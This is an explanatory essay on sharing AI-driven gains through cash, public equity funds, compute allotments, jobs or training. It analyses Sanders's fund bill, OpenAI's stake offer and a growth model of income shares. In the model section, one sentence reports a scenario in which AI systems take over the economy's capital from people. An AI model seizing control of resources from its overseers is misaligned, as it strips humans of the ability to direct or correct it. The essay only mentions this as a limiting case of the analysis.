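# Distributing the gains from AI as ownership, compute or opportunity instead of cash

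## Ownership, compute and opportunity as alternatives to cash

Most people live on what they earn by working, while a much smaller group gets a large part of its income from property such as company shares, buildings and patents. Economists call the part of national income paid for work the labour share and the part paid to owners of property the capital share. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work that people now do for pay, income moves from the labour share to the capital share, and most of those who lose wages own too little to gain from the profits.

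A government could distribute the gains from AI by taxing its owners and sending everyone money. The best-known plan is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Other plans would give people a stake in AI companies, an allotment of computing power, a guaranteed job or a right to retraining. Anyone who proposes one of these alternatives has to explain why cash would not serve people better.

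### Wages, profits and who owns the shares

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the US labour share at 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The 52.8% reported for the second quarter predates a data revision.) The series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of US output. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), wages and benefits made up 49.6% of the whole economy's income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

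Hourly compensation still grew 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau. It is hard to say how much of the decline in the labour share AI explains. The share stood at 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*, so the fall began two decades before today's AI systems existed. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite a finding by Minniti and colleagues that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. They also call AI's economic effects outside narrow uses such as coding disappointing so far.

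The case for acting therefore depends on a forecast of whether machines will be able to do every essential task unaided. According to Growiec and colleagues, human work keeps a lasting share of income while AI remains a tool that needs a person to use it, but nearly all income goes to the owners of computers and robots once machines can do without people.

Inequality then rises as income shifts from wages to capital. The ability to work is spread widely because everyone has one brain, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone earns the same wage and ten people own all the shares. If wages make up 60% of the town's income, the ninety without shares receive 54% of it. If wages fall to 20% and share ownership stays the same, the ninety receive 18%.

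Actual share ownership in the United States is close to the town's. The bottom half of households held 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The top tenth own more than 87%, by Federal Reserve figures that Waya Media reports, which leaves less than 12% for the 40% of households in between. Some sources still give an older figure of 93% for the top tenth, probably because the Federal Reserve corrected an error in its estimates only in March 2024 (see the notes to its *Distributional Financial Accounts*).

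Total wealth, which includes houses and savings, is somewhat less concentrated, but the richest 1% of households still held 31.7% of it in the third quarter of 2025. That was about $55 trillion, roughly as much as the bottom 90% held together. CBS News reports that this is the highest share since the Federal Reserve began tracking it in 1989, and Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes it mainly to three years of stock market gains. Growiec and colleagues compare the distributions by Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

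### Five things a government could hand out

A monthly state pension is a familiar form of **cash**. A UBI would extend such a payment to everyone. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks distinguishes a UBI from the guaranteed income under debate in Canada, which goes only to people below a certain income and shrinks as they earn more.

**Ownership** means an equity stake, which is a part of a company that carries a claim on its profits and sometimes a vote. For example, a cashier might receive shares in her supermarket chain through a staff scheme. Universal basic capital (UBC) would give everyone an equal claim on the income from capital, held directly or through a fund. A sovereign wealth fund, which some American plans call a public wealth fund, is a state-owned fund of investments. Its payout rule sets how much the state may spend or pay out each year. If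 people hold shares directly, it matters a lot whether the shares are transferable, meaning holders may sell them, or non-transferable, meaning they must keep them.

**Compute** is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. A compute allocation gives a person or group an amount or share of that power, or of access to the models, much as a phone contract includes a monthly data allowance.

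A **job guarantee** is a public offer of a paid job to anyone in a defined group who wants one. A town might have to offer a job in its parks or care homes to any resident who has been out of work for a year. A **training entitlement** is a legal right to money or time for training, such as an account from which a warehouse worker can pay for an electrician's course.

The categories overlap. A fund that pays dividends gives people cash, which they can spend as they would a welfare payment. Dividends and welfare payments differ in who owns the source of the money and who sets the amount.

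| What a person receives | Who owns the source | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid from taxes | Private owners and earners, whom the state taxes | The legislature, often in the yearly budget |
| Dividend from a public fund | The state, on citizens' behalf | The payout rule, which a legislature can usually change |
| Shares in the person's own name | The person | Company boards, through the dividend, and the stock market |
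| Compute allocation | Whoever owns the data centres | The law or contract behind the allotment |
| Guaranteed job | Private owners and earners, whom the state taxes | The law that fixes wage and hours |
| Training entitlement | Private owners and earners, whom the state taxes | The law that fixes the sum or the time |

Like cash, jobs and training do not change who owns property. Shares and compute can also turn into cash if recipients may sell them, since someone who sells her allotment on the day it arrives has received cash at that day's price. A ban on selling prevents this, but it leaves some people with something they cannot use.

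### Reasons for preferring something other than cash

Advocates of the alternatives make several claims, and the records of real programmes can test most of them, at least in part.

One argument for ownership is that a stake grows with the economy. A payment of $1,000 a month stays at $1,000 until a legislature raises it, whereas dividends can rise with profits. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, argues that wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots", so sharing it requires broader ownership. But the advantage may come mainly from how the payment is calculated, not from who owns the asset. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a UBI can also bring a lasting reduction in inequality if its amount is tied to capital income and taxes on capital pay for it. Stakes can also shrink. A record 33% of US household wealth was in shares at the end of 2025,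 against about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) warns of painful losses if the AI rally reverses. Testing the argument requires evidence on whether payouts from real funds kept pace with growth and what happened to them in bad years.

Ownership also appeals to countries without large AI companies. Profits that foreign companies earn in these countries flow abroad, and governments may struggle to tax them, but a national fund can buy shares anywhere. Weeks writes that Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of every listed company in the world.

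Unlike cash, shares can also carry votes, which let owners help choose a company's directors and oppose its plans. How much of that power reaches an ordinary citizen depends on who holds the shares. If a state fund holds them, its managers cast the votes, and citizens can influence those votes only through elections. The relevant evidence is whether public owners have used their votes and whether companies changed course as a result.

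Another argument for ownership is that it offers protection from annual budget politics. A legislature can trim a cash benefit every year, but it should find it harder to raid a fund with a standing payout rule, and harder still to take back shares that people hold in their own names. Weeks sees the legislature's control as an advantage of cash, because voters can debate a government cheque, organise for a larger one and remove the politicians who run it badly. On this view, a stake in assets under the influence of AI companies would make people customers instead of citizens. The history of the funds has to be checked to see whether payout rules have restrained politicians.

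The argument for jobs and training is that work has value apart from the wage. Recipients in a large American cash trial often spoke of unemployment with guilt or frustration and saw work as essential to their independence, according to Yahoo Finance's *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* (2026). But they live in a society where most working-age adults have jobs, and unemployment may hurt less where it is common. It is also unclear whether a job that exists mainly to keep someone occupied does as much good as one that somebody needs done. Job guarantee pilots can provide evidence on this, but little evidence on how people would feel about unemployment if it were common.

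### The case for cash

Cash is simple to pay out, and recipients choose how to use it. The same $500 can cover a car repair for one household and childcare for another, while a training voucher would help neither. Weeks points out that nobody can pay the rent with compute. Officials don't need to know what each person lacks to hand out money, but they have to guess when they hand out courses, jobs or computing time.

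The usual objection to cash is its cost, but headline figures mislead. Weeks cites a February 2025 estimate by Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer that a federal basic income would cost about 107 billion Canadian dollars a year before offsets and between 3.6 and 5 billion after them. The range depends on whether the payment replaces existing benefits or comes on top of them. A more serious difficulty is that cash on the scale of lost wages would require heavy taxes on those who gain from AI, and they would resist. A public fund has the same problem, since somebody has to give up the shares or money to start it.

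### Sam Altman's change of position

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has backed cash, compute and ownership at different times. In January 2016, *Basic Income* (Altman, 2016), a post for the start-up investor Y Combinator, offered to fund a study of giving people "enough money to live on with no strings attached", because there was little data on how it would work. That May, *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016) announced a pilot in Oakland, California. The full trial that followed gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years.

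In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that everyone might get a "slice" of the computing power behind GPT-7, which did not yet exist, to use, resell or donate to cancer research. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying that what people would get "is not dollars" but part of the productivity. He had not given up on cash, though. TechSpot reports that he said in the same interview that "if you could just give people money, they would make good decisions".

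In spring 2026 Altman went further and said he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. Weeks quotes him as favouring instead "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund that April. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported that in June Altman told Senator Bernie Sanders that he too wanted the public to hold equity in AI companies, though not the 50% that Sanders was seeking.

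Altman's move from cash to ownership was less sudden than the quotations suggest. Gardels recalls that Altman earlier proposed taxing large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares to a fund. The cash trial did not provide a reason for the change. It compared people who received $1,000 a month with people who received much less, and nobody in it received shares or compute, so it cannot show that either would have done better. Altman also has a financial interest in the answer because his company sells access to compute. Weeks objects that tech leaders' proposals run redistribution through infrastructure the leaders own and serve as alternatives to taxing them. This doesn't prove Altman wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources.

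### How researchers find out what a programme did

If 70% of the people who finish a retraining course find work, that is weak evidence that the course works, because people who sign up and finish might have found work anyway. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened to the same people without the course, and they can do this in three main ways.

A **randomised trial** decides by lottery who gets the programme. With enough people, the lottery makes the two groups alike in age, ambition, health and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a later gap between them reflects the programme or luck. Luck matters less in larger groups. If two extra people find work, the employment rate rises by 1.6 percentage points in a group of 125, the number who received money in a trial in Stockton, California, but by only 0.2 points in a group of 1,000. However, a trial pays a few people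 for a few years while prices, wages and taxes around them stay the same, and the recipients know that the money will stop. A permanent payment to a whole country could have different effects.

A **natural experiment** uses an event or rule that researchers did not choose and that affected some people but not others. For example, a government might open a training scheme to everyone born after 1 January of some year. People born in the last week of December can fairly be compared with those born a week later, since a few days' difference in age should hardly matter. Researchers can also compare a region that adopts a policy with a neighbour that does not. If employment rises by three points in the first region and two in the neighbour, they attribute one point of the rise to the policy. This assumes that employment would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions, which researchers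 can check against earlier years but cannot prove.

Some policies cover a whole state or country that has no close match, such as Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. To estimate the effect of such a policy, researchers build a **synthetic control**, a weighted mix of other places that resembles the state or country before the policy and serves as the comparison afterwards. The mix might be 40% of one state, 35% of another and 25% of a third, with the weights chosen so that its employment rate tracks the real state's for years before the policy starts. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two once the policy begins. To judge whether the gap could be chance, researchers repeat the exercise on states that never had the policy and see how often a gap as large appears. The method fails if something else affects only the state in question at about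 the same time, such as a jump in the price of oil for an oil state.

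## The plans for public stakes in AI companies

Proposals to share AI profits with the public are older than ChatGPT. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. Under their illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing until its yearly profit passes 0.1% of world output, currently more than $100 billion. It then gives 1% of the next slice of profit, rising to 50% of any profit above 10% of world output. Signing the promise costs almost nothing, because few companies expect to make that much. A company that did would have a strong incentive to escape the promise and the legal resources to try.

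Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed yearly taxes of 2.5% on large companies, payable in shares, and 2.5% on the value of land, payable in cash. Altman estimated that within a decade each of 250 million American adults would receive about $13,500 a year, assuming that company and land values doubled. The public's shareholding would grow slowly, to about 22% of each company after ten years if nobody sold.

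### OpenAI's fund and the White House talks

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. According to The Financial Express, the fund would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been privately pitching a government ownership stake to Trump administration officials well before Senator Sanders made his own proposal public.

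In early June President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him describing arrangements in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Vice President JD Vance said that Trump prefers equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware.

The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5% of the company. OpenAI's executives had suggested that all the leading American AI companies do the same, according to Egypt Independent's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026). The shares would go into a vehicle modelled on Alaska's oil fund. A March funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so 5% would be worth $42.6 billion.

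A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The article mentions Trump Accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children, as one possible place to hold the shares. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, and the plan might need an act of Congress. The White House had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a brief for Congress dated 28 August.

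Anthropic has been vaguer. It has suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", which Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes as support for his bill. It also told reporters that it was exploring a "digital dividend". In a June essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably make long-term income support necessary. He suggested paying for a UBI through taxes on companies or on capital gains, and called universal capital accounts "another vehicle". Neither Anthropic nor Amodei offered the company's own shares in these statements.

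In August, OpenAI announced $1 million in grants, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, for 14 independent projects. One will compare employee ownership, citizen investment, pension-based ownership and social wealth funds, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The results are due in 2027.

### The Intel precedent

The federal government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion, which came out of grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Forkast describes the stake as passive and non-voting. But according to Intel's announcement, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions.

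Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the stake brought in no yearly income when the government acquired it, and citizens receive no payments from it.

The Congressional Research Service describes several related deals. The Commerce Department has arranged $2 billion for nine quantum computing companies and $874 million for seven semiconductor companies. The government also demanded a "golden share" in US Steel, a special share that can carry a veto over major decisions, before it approved a Japanese takeover of the company. In each case the government gave money or permission in return for its stake. OpenAI, by contrast, would give its shares away, at least on paper, and Sanders would take shares by law.

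### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Under the bill, a company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a tax in its own shares. AI sales include data centres, AI chips, advanced robots and models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, so the bill would cover chipmakers as well as chatbot developers.

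Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until it held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The new shares would have to match the old ones class by class, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes.

Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but every time a covered company issued a share to an investor or an employee, it would have to issue another to the fund. If a company raised $10 billion from investors, its value would rise by $10 billion and the fund would still own half, so $5 billion of value would pass from the existing private owners to the fund. AI developers raise money often, so these later transfers could matter as much as the first.

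An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's approval, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House submit. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, and could not work for those companies for five years after leaving the commission.

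The commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. Half the votes is just short of a majority, but the commission would usually win because some private shareholders never vote. Sanders told reporters that he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", which he thinks Altman's version lacks.

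The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days, and it would bar any company with another line of business from owning part of an AI business. On a plain reading, Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI, which Forkast puts at about 27%.

Each year Congress could appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, for direct payments and for needs such as health care, education and housing. One of the main arguments for ownership over cash is that it protects payments from yearly budget politics. The bill gives up much of that protection, because Congress could cut the payment by appropriating less.

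Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In mid-August it had one sponsor, and the Senate Finance Committee had taken no action on it since June, according to BillTrack50. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### Plans in other countries

Other governments have put public money into AI companies, mostly to build up an industry. The United Kingdom launched a £500 million venture fund in 2026 to support domestic start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. China has invested through state-backed venture funds for more than a decade, often in return for some say in company decisions. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that 71% of Chinese AI companies with both state and private venture money got the state money first. Neither country has set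 up payments to citizens from these funds.

South Korea has come closer to the American proposals, though only in discussion. In March 2025, Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency three months later, suggested that if a Korean company on the scale of Nvidia emerged, the public might own 30% of it and the country would rely less on taxes.

### What a stake would pay

Sanders's office expects the fund to start at $7 trillion and to pay everyone more than $1,000 a year (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Since $7 trillion is half of the covered companies' combined value, they must be worth about $14 trillion together. The table shows how much each of 340 million people would receive from three possible holdings, all with the same 5% payout.

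| Public holding | Value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person | Per person if values halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 | $3 |
| 5% of all covered companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 | $51 |
| 50% of all covered companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 | $515 |

The middle row overstates the payment from OpenAI's proposal, which covered the leading AI companies but not the chipmakers and data centre owners that Sanders would include. Even the yearly payment in the bottom row is only about what the American cash trial that Altman helped to fund paid each month. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need about $82 trillion to give everyone in America $1,000 a month. That is nearly half of what all American households owned in late 2025.

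The source of the cash is also unclear. A share produces cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells it. Companies without profits rarely pay dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. He nevertheless said the payments would come from dividends, and the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares.

If the covered companies did start paying dividends, they would have to pay out $700 billion in total to send the fund $350 billion, because a company pays the same dividend on every share. That is more than the AI-related investment projected for the United States in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service puts at close to $600 billion. Dividends of 1% of market value would be more plausible and would bring the fund $70 billion, or about $206 a person.

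The fund could instead sell shares. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, it would own about 30% of the companies after ten years instead of 50%. If share prices rose by 5% a year, the payments would stay about the same in dollars while the public's share of the votes shrank. So the cheques and the public control that Sanders promises would conflict until the companies earn enough to pay large dividends.

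Valuations could also fall. The Congressional Research Service notes that US share prices were historically high in August 2026 and that booms in new technology have often ended in crashes. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost about 78% between 2000 and 2002. A fall of that size would cut the $1,029 to about $226. The bill averages the fund's value over only a single year, so the drop would reach households quickly.

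Sanders's office says that if values fall, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. An owner of half a company bears half of any fall in its value, and a household that had come to count on $1,000 would feel the loss.

The $7 trillion figure is probably too high because it uses current share prices, which investors set for companies that exist to make money for them. They would pay less for a company whose directors may put other goals first and which must give the state a matching share whenever it issues a new one.

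One advantage of AI shares in particular is that they should pay most when people need the money most. If AI replaces a lot of paid work, the companies that sell it should become very profitable. If AI disappoints, the stake would pay little, but more people would still have their wages. The exception would be a crash that caused a recession, because people would lose jobs and payments together.

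### Owning the companies and regulating them

Critics on the right mainly object that the government would profit from the success of companies it regulates. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned against nationalisation and was alarmed by federal stakes in general (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government cannot stay neutral as an owner when it also buys from these companies, taxes them and can prosecute them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute worries in The Financial Express that the Intel deal would make officials care more about whether the investment pays off than about the public interest.

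The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. On $100 billion of taxable profit it collects $21 billion. A 5% stake would add a claim to about $4 billion of the remainder, and a 50% stake almost $40 billion. OpenAI's offer would therefore somewhat strengthen the temptation this interest already creates, while Sanders's bill would nearly triple the interest.

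A public stake also differs from a tax in that its value changes immediately. If regulators delayed a new model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, a 5% public stake would lose $4.3 billion that day, and a 50% stake would lose $42.6 billion. Tax receipts would fall too, but later and less visibly.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), who support public stakes, argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership. Sanders's bill does not ask the commission to maximise returns and gives its members fixed terms. Norway has long separated the ministry that owns its fund from the managers who run it. But a separate manager solves only part of the problem, because Congress would both write the AI laws and spend the fund's money, and its members would answer to voters who receive the cheques.

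### Whether a gift buys lenient rules

A voluntary stake raises the further worry that the company expects something in return. The timing of OpenAI's offer added to this worry. In June the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and on 30 June Anthropic said the government had lifted export controls on its most advanced models after negotiations. News of OpenAI's 5% offer came two days later. Axios noted that a government with a stake would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

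The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggests that OpenAI may want goodwill with Trump and government contracts. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. A government that owns part of a failing company is more likely to rescue it. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could still pay for one with other money.

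None of this proves that OpenAI sought a favour, and Altman had been advocating public ownership since 2021. But there is a precedent for linking payments to government approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia and AMD reportedly obtained licences to export chips after they agreed to share revenue with the government. A law that set the same stake for every company and left officials no room to bargain would remove most of the suspicion, which is a reason to go through Congress even when the companies are willing.

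### Courts and borders

The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the compulsory transfer in S. 4825 as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on shares. The bill therefore calls its tax an excise on AI activity, because an excise only has to be uniform across the country.

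Judges may not accept the label, because a charge of half the company for doing $200 million of business looks a lot like a tax on owning the company. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans' shares of foreign companies' undistributed profits but deliberately left open whether Congress may tax wealth itself. American Action Forum points out that the bill would also override company rules on issuing shares, including any requirement for a shareholder vote.

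DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The bill's rationale is that AI is itself a public resource, because companies trained it on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. I think this argument supports some public claim better than it supports the bill's. Chips and data centres aren't made from training data, and the people who wrote that data live all over the world, while the payments would go only to Americans.

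Companies might also leave the country. Under the bill, a foreign company that takes over an American AI company would still owe the tax if the old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did significant business there. These rules don't cover companies that start abroad, so a founder who expected to succeed would have a good reason to set up in Toronto or London.

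The sales threshold would lead some owners to stop growing their companies or sell to a foreign buyer. An AI company worth $5 billion with $199 million in sales would owe nothing, but a few million dollars of extra sales would cost its owners $2.5 billion. A 5% stake would make this jump smaller. A yearly levy of 2.5%, like the one Altman proposed in 2021, would make it much smaller but would not remove it, because his levy also applied only to companies above a certain valuation.

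### Shares or public services

Some people accept that the public should benefit from AI but doubt that shares are the way to do it. *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024), by Bruce Schneier and others, argues for AI models that governments develop and run. OpenAI's "right to AI" would give people access to the technology. Services like these keep working when share prices fall, and they don't give the government a reason to protect a company's profits.

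On the other hand, a public model would have to keep up with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a government that backed the wrong design would get little in return. With a fund that holds shares in every company, the government does not need to predict which one will succeed. The fund can also pay for services, as Sanders's bill allows.

The choice depends partly on the amount. A payment of $6 a person each year would make little difference to anyone, but the total of $2.1 billion is about a quarter of the yearly budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. A stake of that size would do more good if the money were spent in one place. At $1,029 a person, a poor family of four would receive more than $4,000 a year and might reasonably prefer the cash.

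## What economic models say about owning capital and receiving transfers

Whether a family does better owning capital or receiving cash depends partly on what happens to its wages, which AI might raise, lower or nearly eliminate. In their September 2026 survey of policies, Growiec and colleagues compared the main proposals in a single, simple model of the economy under different assumptions about AI.

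### How income divides between hardware, people and software

Output in the model needs physical capital and thinking. Physical capital is everything that acts on the world, including buildings, lorries, computer chips and robots. People and AI software supply the thinking, which the paper calls the cognitive input:

cognitive input = G(human work, AI software)

output = F(physical capital, cognitive input)

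Growiec and colleagues assume that physical capital and thinking are poor substitutes. For example, a lorry can't move goods without a driver, and adding a second lorry doesn't help. When two inputs are poor substitutes, the scarcer one receives the larger share of income.

The outcome then depends on whether AI can work without people. If AI remains a tool that people must use, a shortage of people limits the total amount of thinking, however good the software becomes. If AI can do every essential task alone, thinking can grow without limit, and hardware becomes scarce instead of people.

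The table shows the difference with illustrative numbers. AI software grows a hundredfold while the number of people and the amount of hardware stay the same. In both cases hardware and thinking are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of one half).

| | Hardware's share of income | People's share | AI software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| AI as a tool | 57% | 43% | 0.4% |
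| Full automation | 97% | 0.03% | 3% |

When AI is a tool, workers' share of income rises because workers become scarce relative to software. Under full automation, workers compete with software that anyone can copy, and almost all income goes to the owners of the machines it runs on. Capital's share of income approaches 100% as software grows relative to hardware.

Partial automation falls between these two cases. AI does some essential tasks unaided, and people move to the others. Automated work becomes cheap, so a growing part of spending goes to the work that still needs a person. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it explains why haircuts have become more expensive although barbers work no faster than before. Workers keep a share of income in the long run, as they do when AI is a tool, but output rises much further along the way and inequality may stay high for longer.

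### Why training loses its effect

Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They use logarithms, so that only proportional gaps count. Inequality in what people own and can do is then a sum:

(capital share)² × inequality in capital + (human share)² × inequality in skills + (AI share)² × inequality in AI ownership + overlap terms

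The overlap terms are positive because people with high wages also tend to own more.

Each weight is the square of an income share, so changes in the shares have large effects. If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 20%, the weight on inequality in skills falls from 0.36 to 0.04, and a training programme that evens out skills does a ninth as much to reduce overall inequality. If capital's share meanwhile rises from 40% to 80%, its weight rises from 0.16 to 0.64, and spreading ownership does four times as much. Under full automation, the weight on skills approaches zero and the weight on capital approaches one.

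This produces the paper's ranking of policies. In each row except the first, the government pays out the revenue as a UBI that grows with the economy.

| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Long-run inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including compute and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of tradable permits to build compute and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
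| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI software, such as a charge per token | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A software tax comes last because software's share of income eventually tends to zero. In the short run, though, such a tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, since AI software has even fewer owners than other capital.

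The software tax's low rank is less certain than the rest of the table because it depends on software continuing to grow faster than hardware. But one of the paper's baseline assumptions is that hardware and total cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run. In that case, under the paper's formula, the capital share stays constant at some level below 100%, and under full automation the rest goes to the owners of AI software. Wages would still dwindle, but a software tax would keep raising money.

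The ranking also assumes that people stay in control of AI. The paper describes a scenario in which AI systems take over the capital, and in that case no redistributive policy would matter much.

### Ten people and one owner

A ten-person economy shows how the policies affect individual incomes. Everyone earns the same wage, but one person owns 90% of the capital and the other nine split the rest. Output starts at 100 with a capital share of 40%, so each of the nine earns 6 in wages and 0.4 from capital. AI then doubles output to 200 and raises the capital share to 80%. Each of the nine now earns 4 in wages and 1.8 from capital.

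| | Each of the nine | The owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6.4 | 42 |
| After AI, no policy | 5.8 | 148 |
| A public fund holds 25% of all capital and pays everyone equally | 9.3 | 116 |
| A 25% tax on capital income, paid out equally | 9.3 | 116 |
| A cash payment frozen at 1 | 6.7 | 140 |
| Training that raises one worker's wage by a fifth | 6.6 for that worker, 5.8 for the rest | 148 |

The fund and the tax give identical results because each takes 40, a quarter of all capital income, and hands 4 to each person. Growiec and colleagues conclude more generally that the two produce the same distribution of income after tax, although only the tax leaves ownership of the capital unchanged.

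Freezing the payment matters far more than choosing between a fund and a tax. Before AI, a 25% capital tax would have given each person a payment of 1. If the legislature never raises that payment, a tax of about 6% can pay for it in the larger economy after AI, and the owner keeps nearly all the growth.

In the same example, a fund with 5% of the capital would be enough to keep the nine from becoming poorer, but it would need half of all capital to restore the 58% of output they had before AI. Senator Sanders's bill would take half of the large AI companies, which are only part of the country's capital.

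The fund in the example got its shares for free. If the government had borrowed to buy them at the market price, it would owe interest every year, and only the return left after interest would go to the ten people.

### Whether a UBI alone leaves inequality unchanged

Growiec and colleagues write that a UBI by itself is neutral for inequality, because adding the same sum to every income leaves the variance unchanged. This is true of income gaps measured in money. But their own formula divides each income by the average, so that proportional growth doesn't count as a change in inequality. A payment from outside raises the average and therefore reduces inequality by that measure.

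Suppose each of the ten people receives 4 from a newly discovered oil field, raising the average income from 20 to 24. The absolute gaps between their incomes stay the same, but the variance of relative incomes falls by 31% and the Gini coefficient by 17%. According to a footnote in the paper, the Gini coefficient would be "slightly affected", which understates the effect of a large payment.

The error has little effect on the ranking. Within one country the money usually has to come from residents, so the average does not rise. If everyone pays 4 in tax and receives 4 back, nothing changes, and if the owner pays most of the tax, inequality falls because of the tax. The paper is therefore right that the main question is who pays. But a government that could collect money from foreign AI companies would reduce inequality at home by handing it out equally.

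### What happens when people can sell, save or leave

Growiec and colleagues insist that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate holdings of universal basic capital, because otherwise its effect on inequality "would collapse". In the ten-person economy, if investors want a 5% return, a claim that pays 4 a year sells for 80, fifteen times what one of the nine receives in a year from wages and her own capital. Someone with debts or a sick child has good reason to sell. Once all nine have sold to the owner and spent the money, each is left with 5.3 a year. That is less than the 5.8 they would have had with no policy, because the fund took a quarter of their own small holdings. The countries that gave citizens shares they could sell have tested this prediction.

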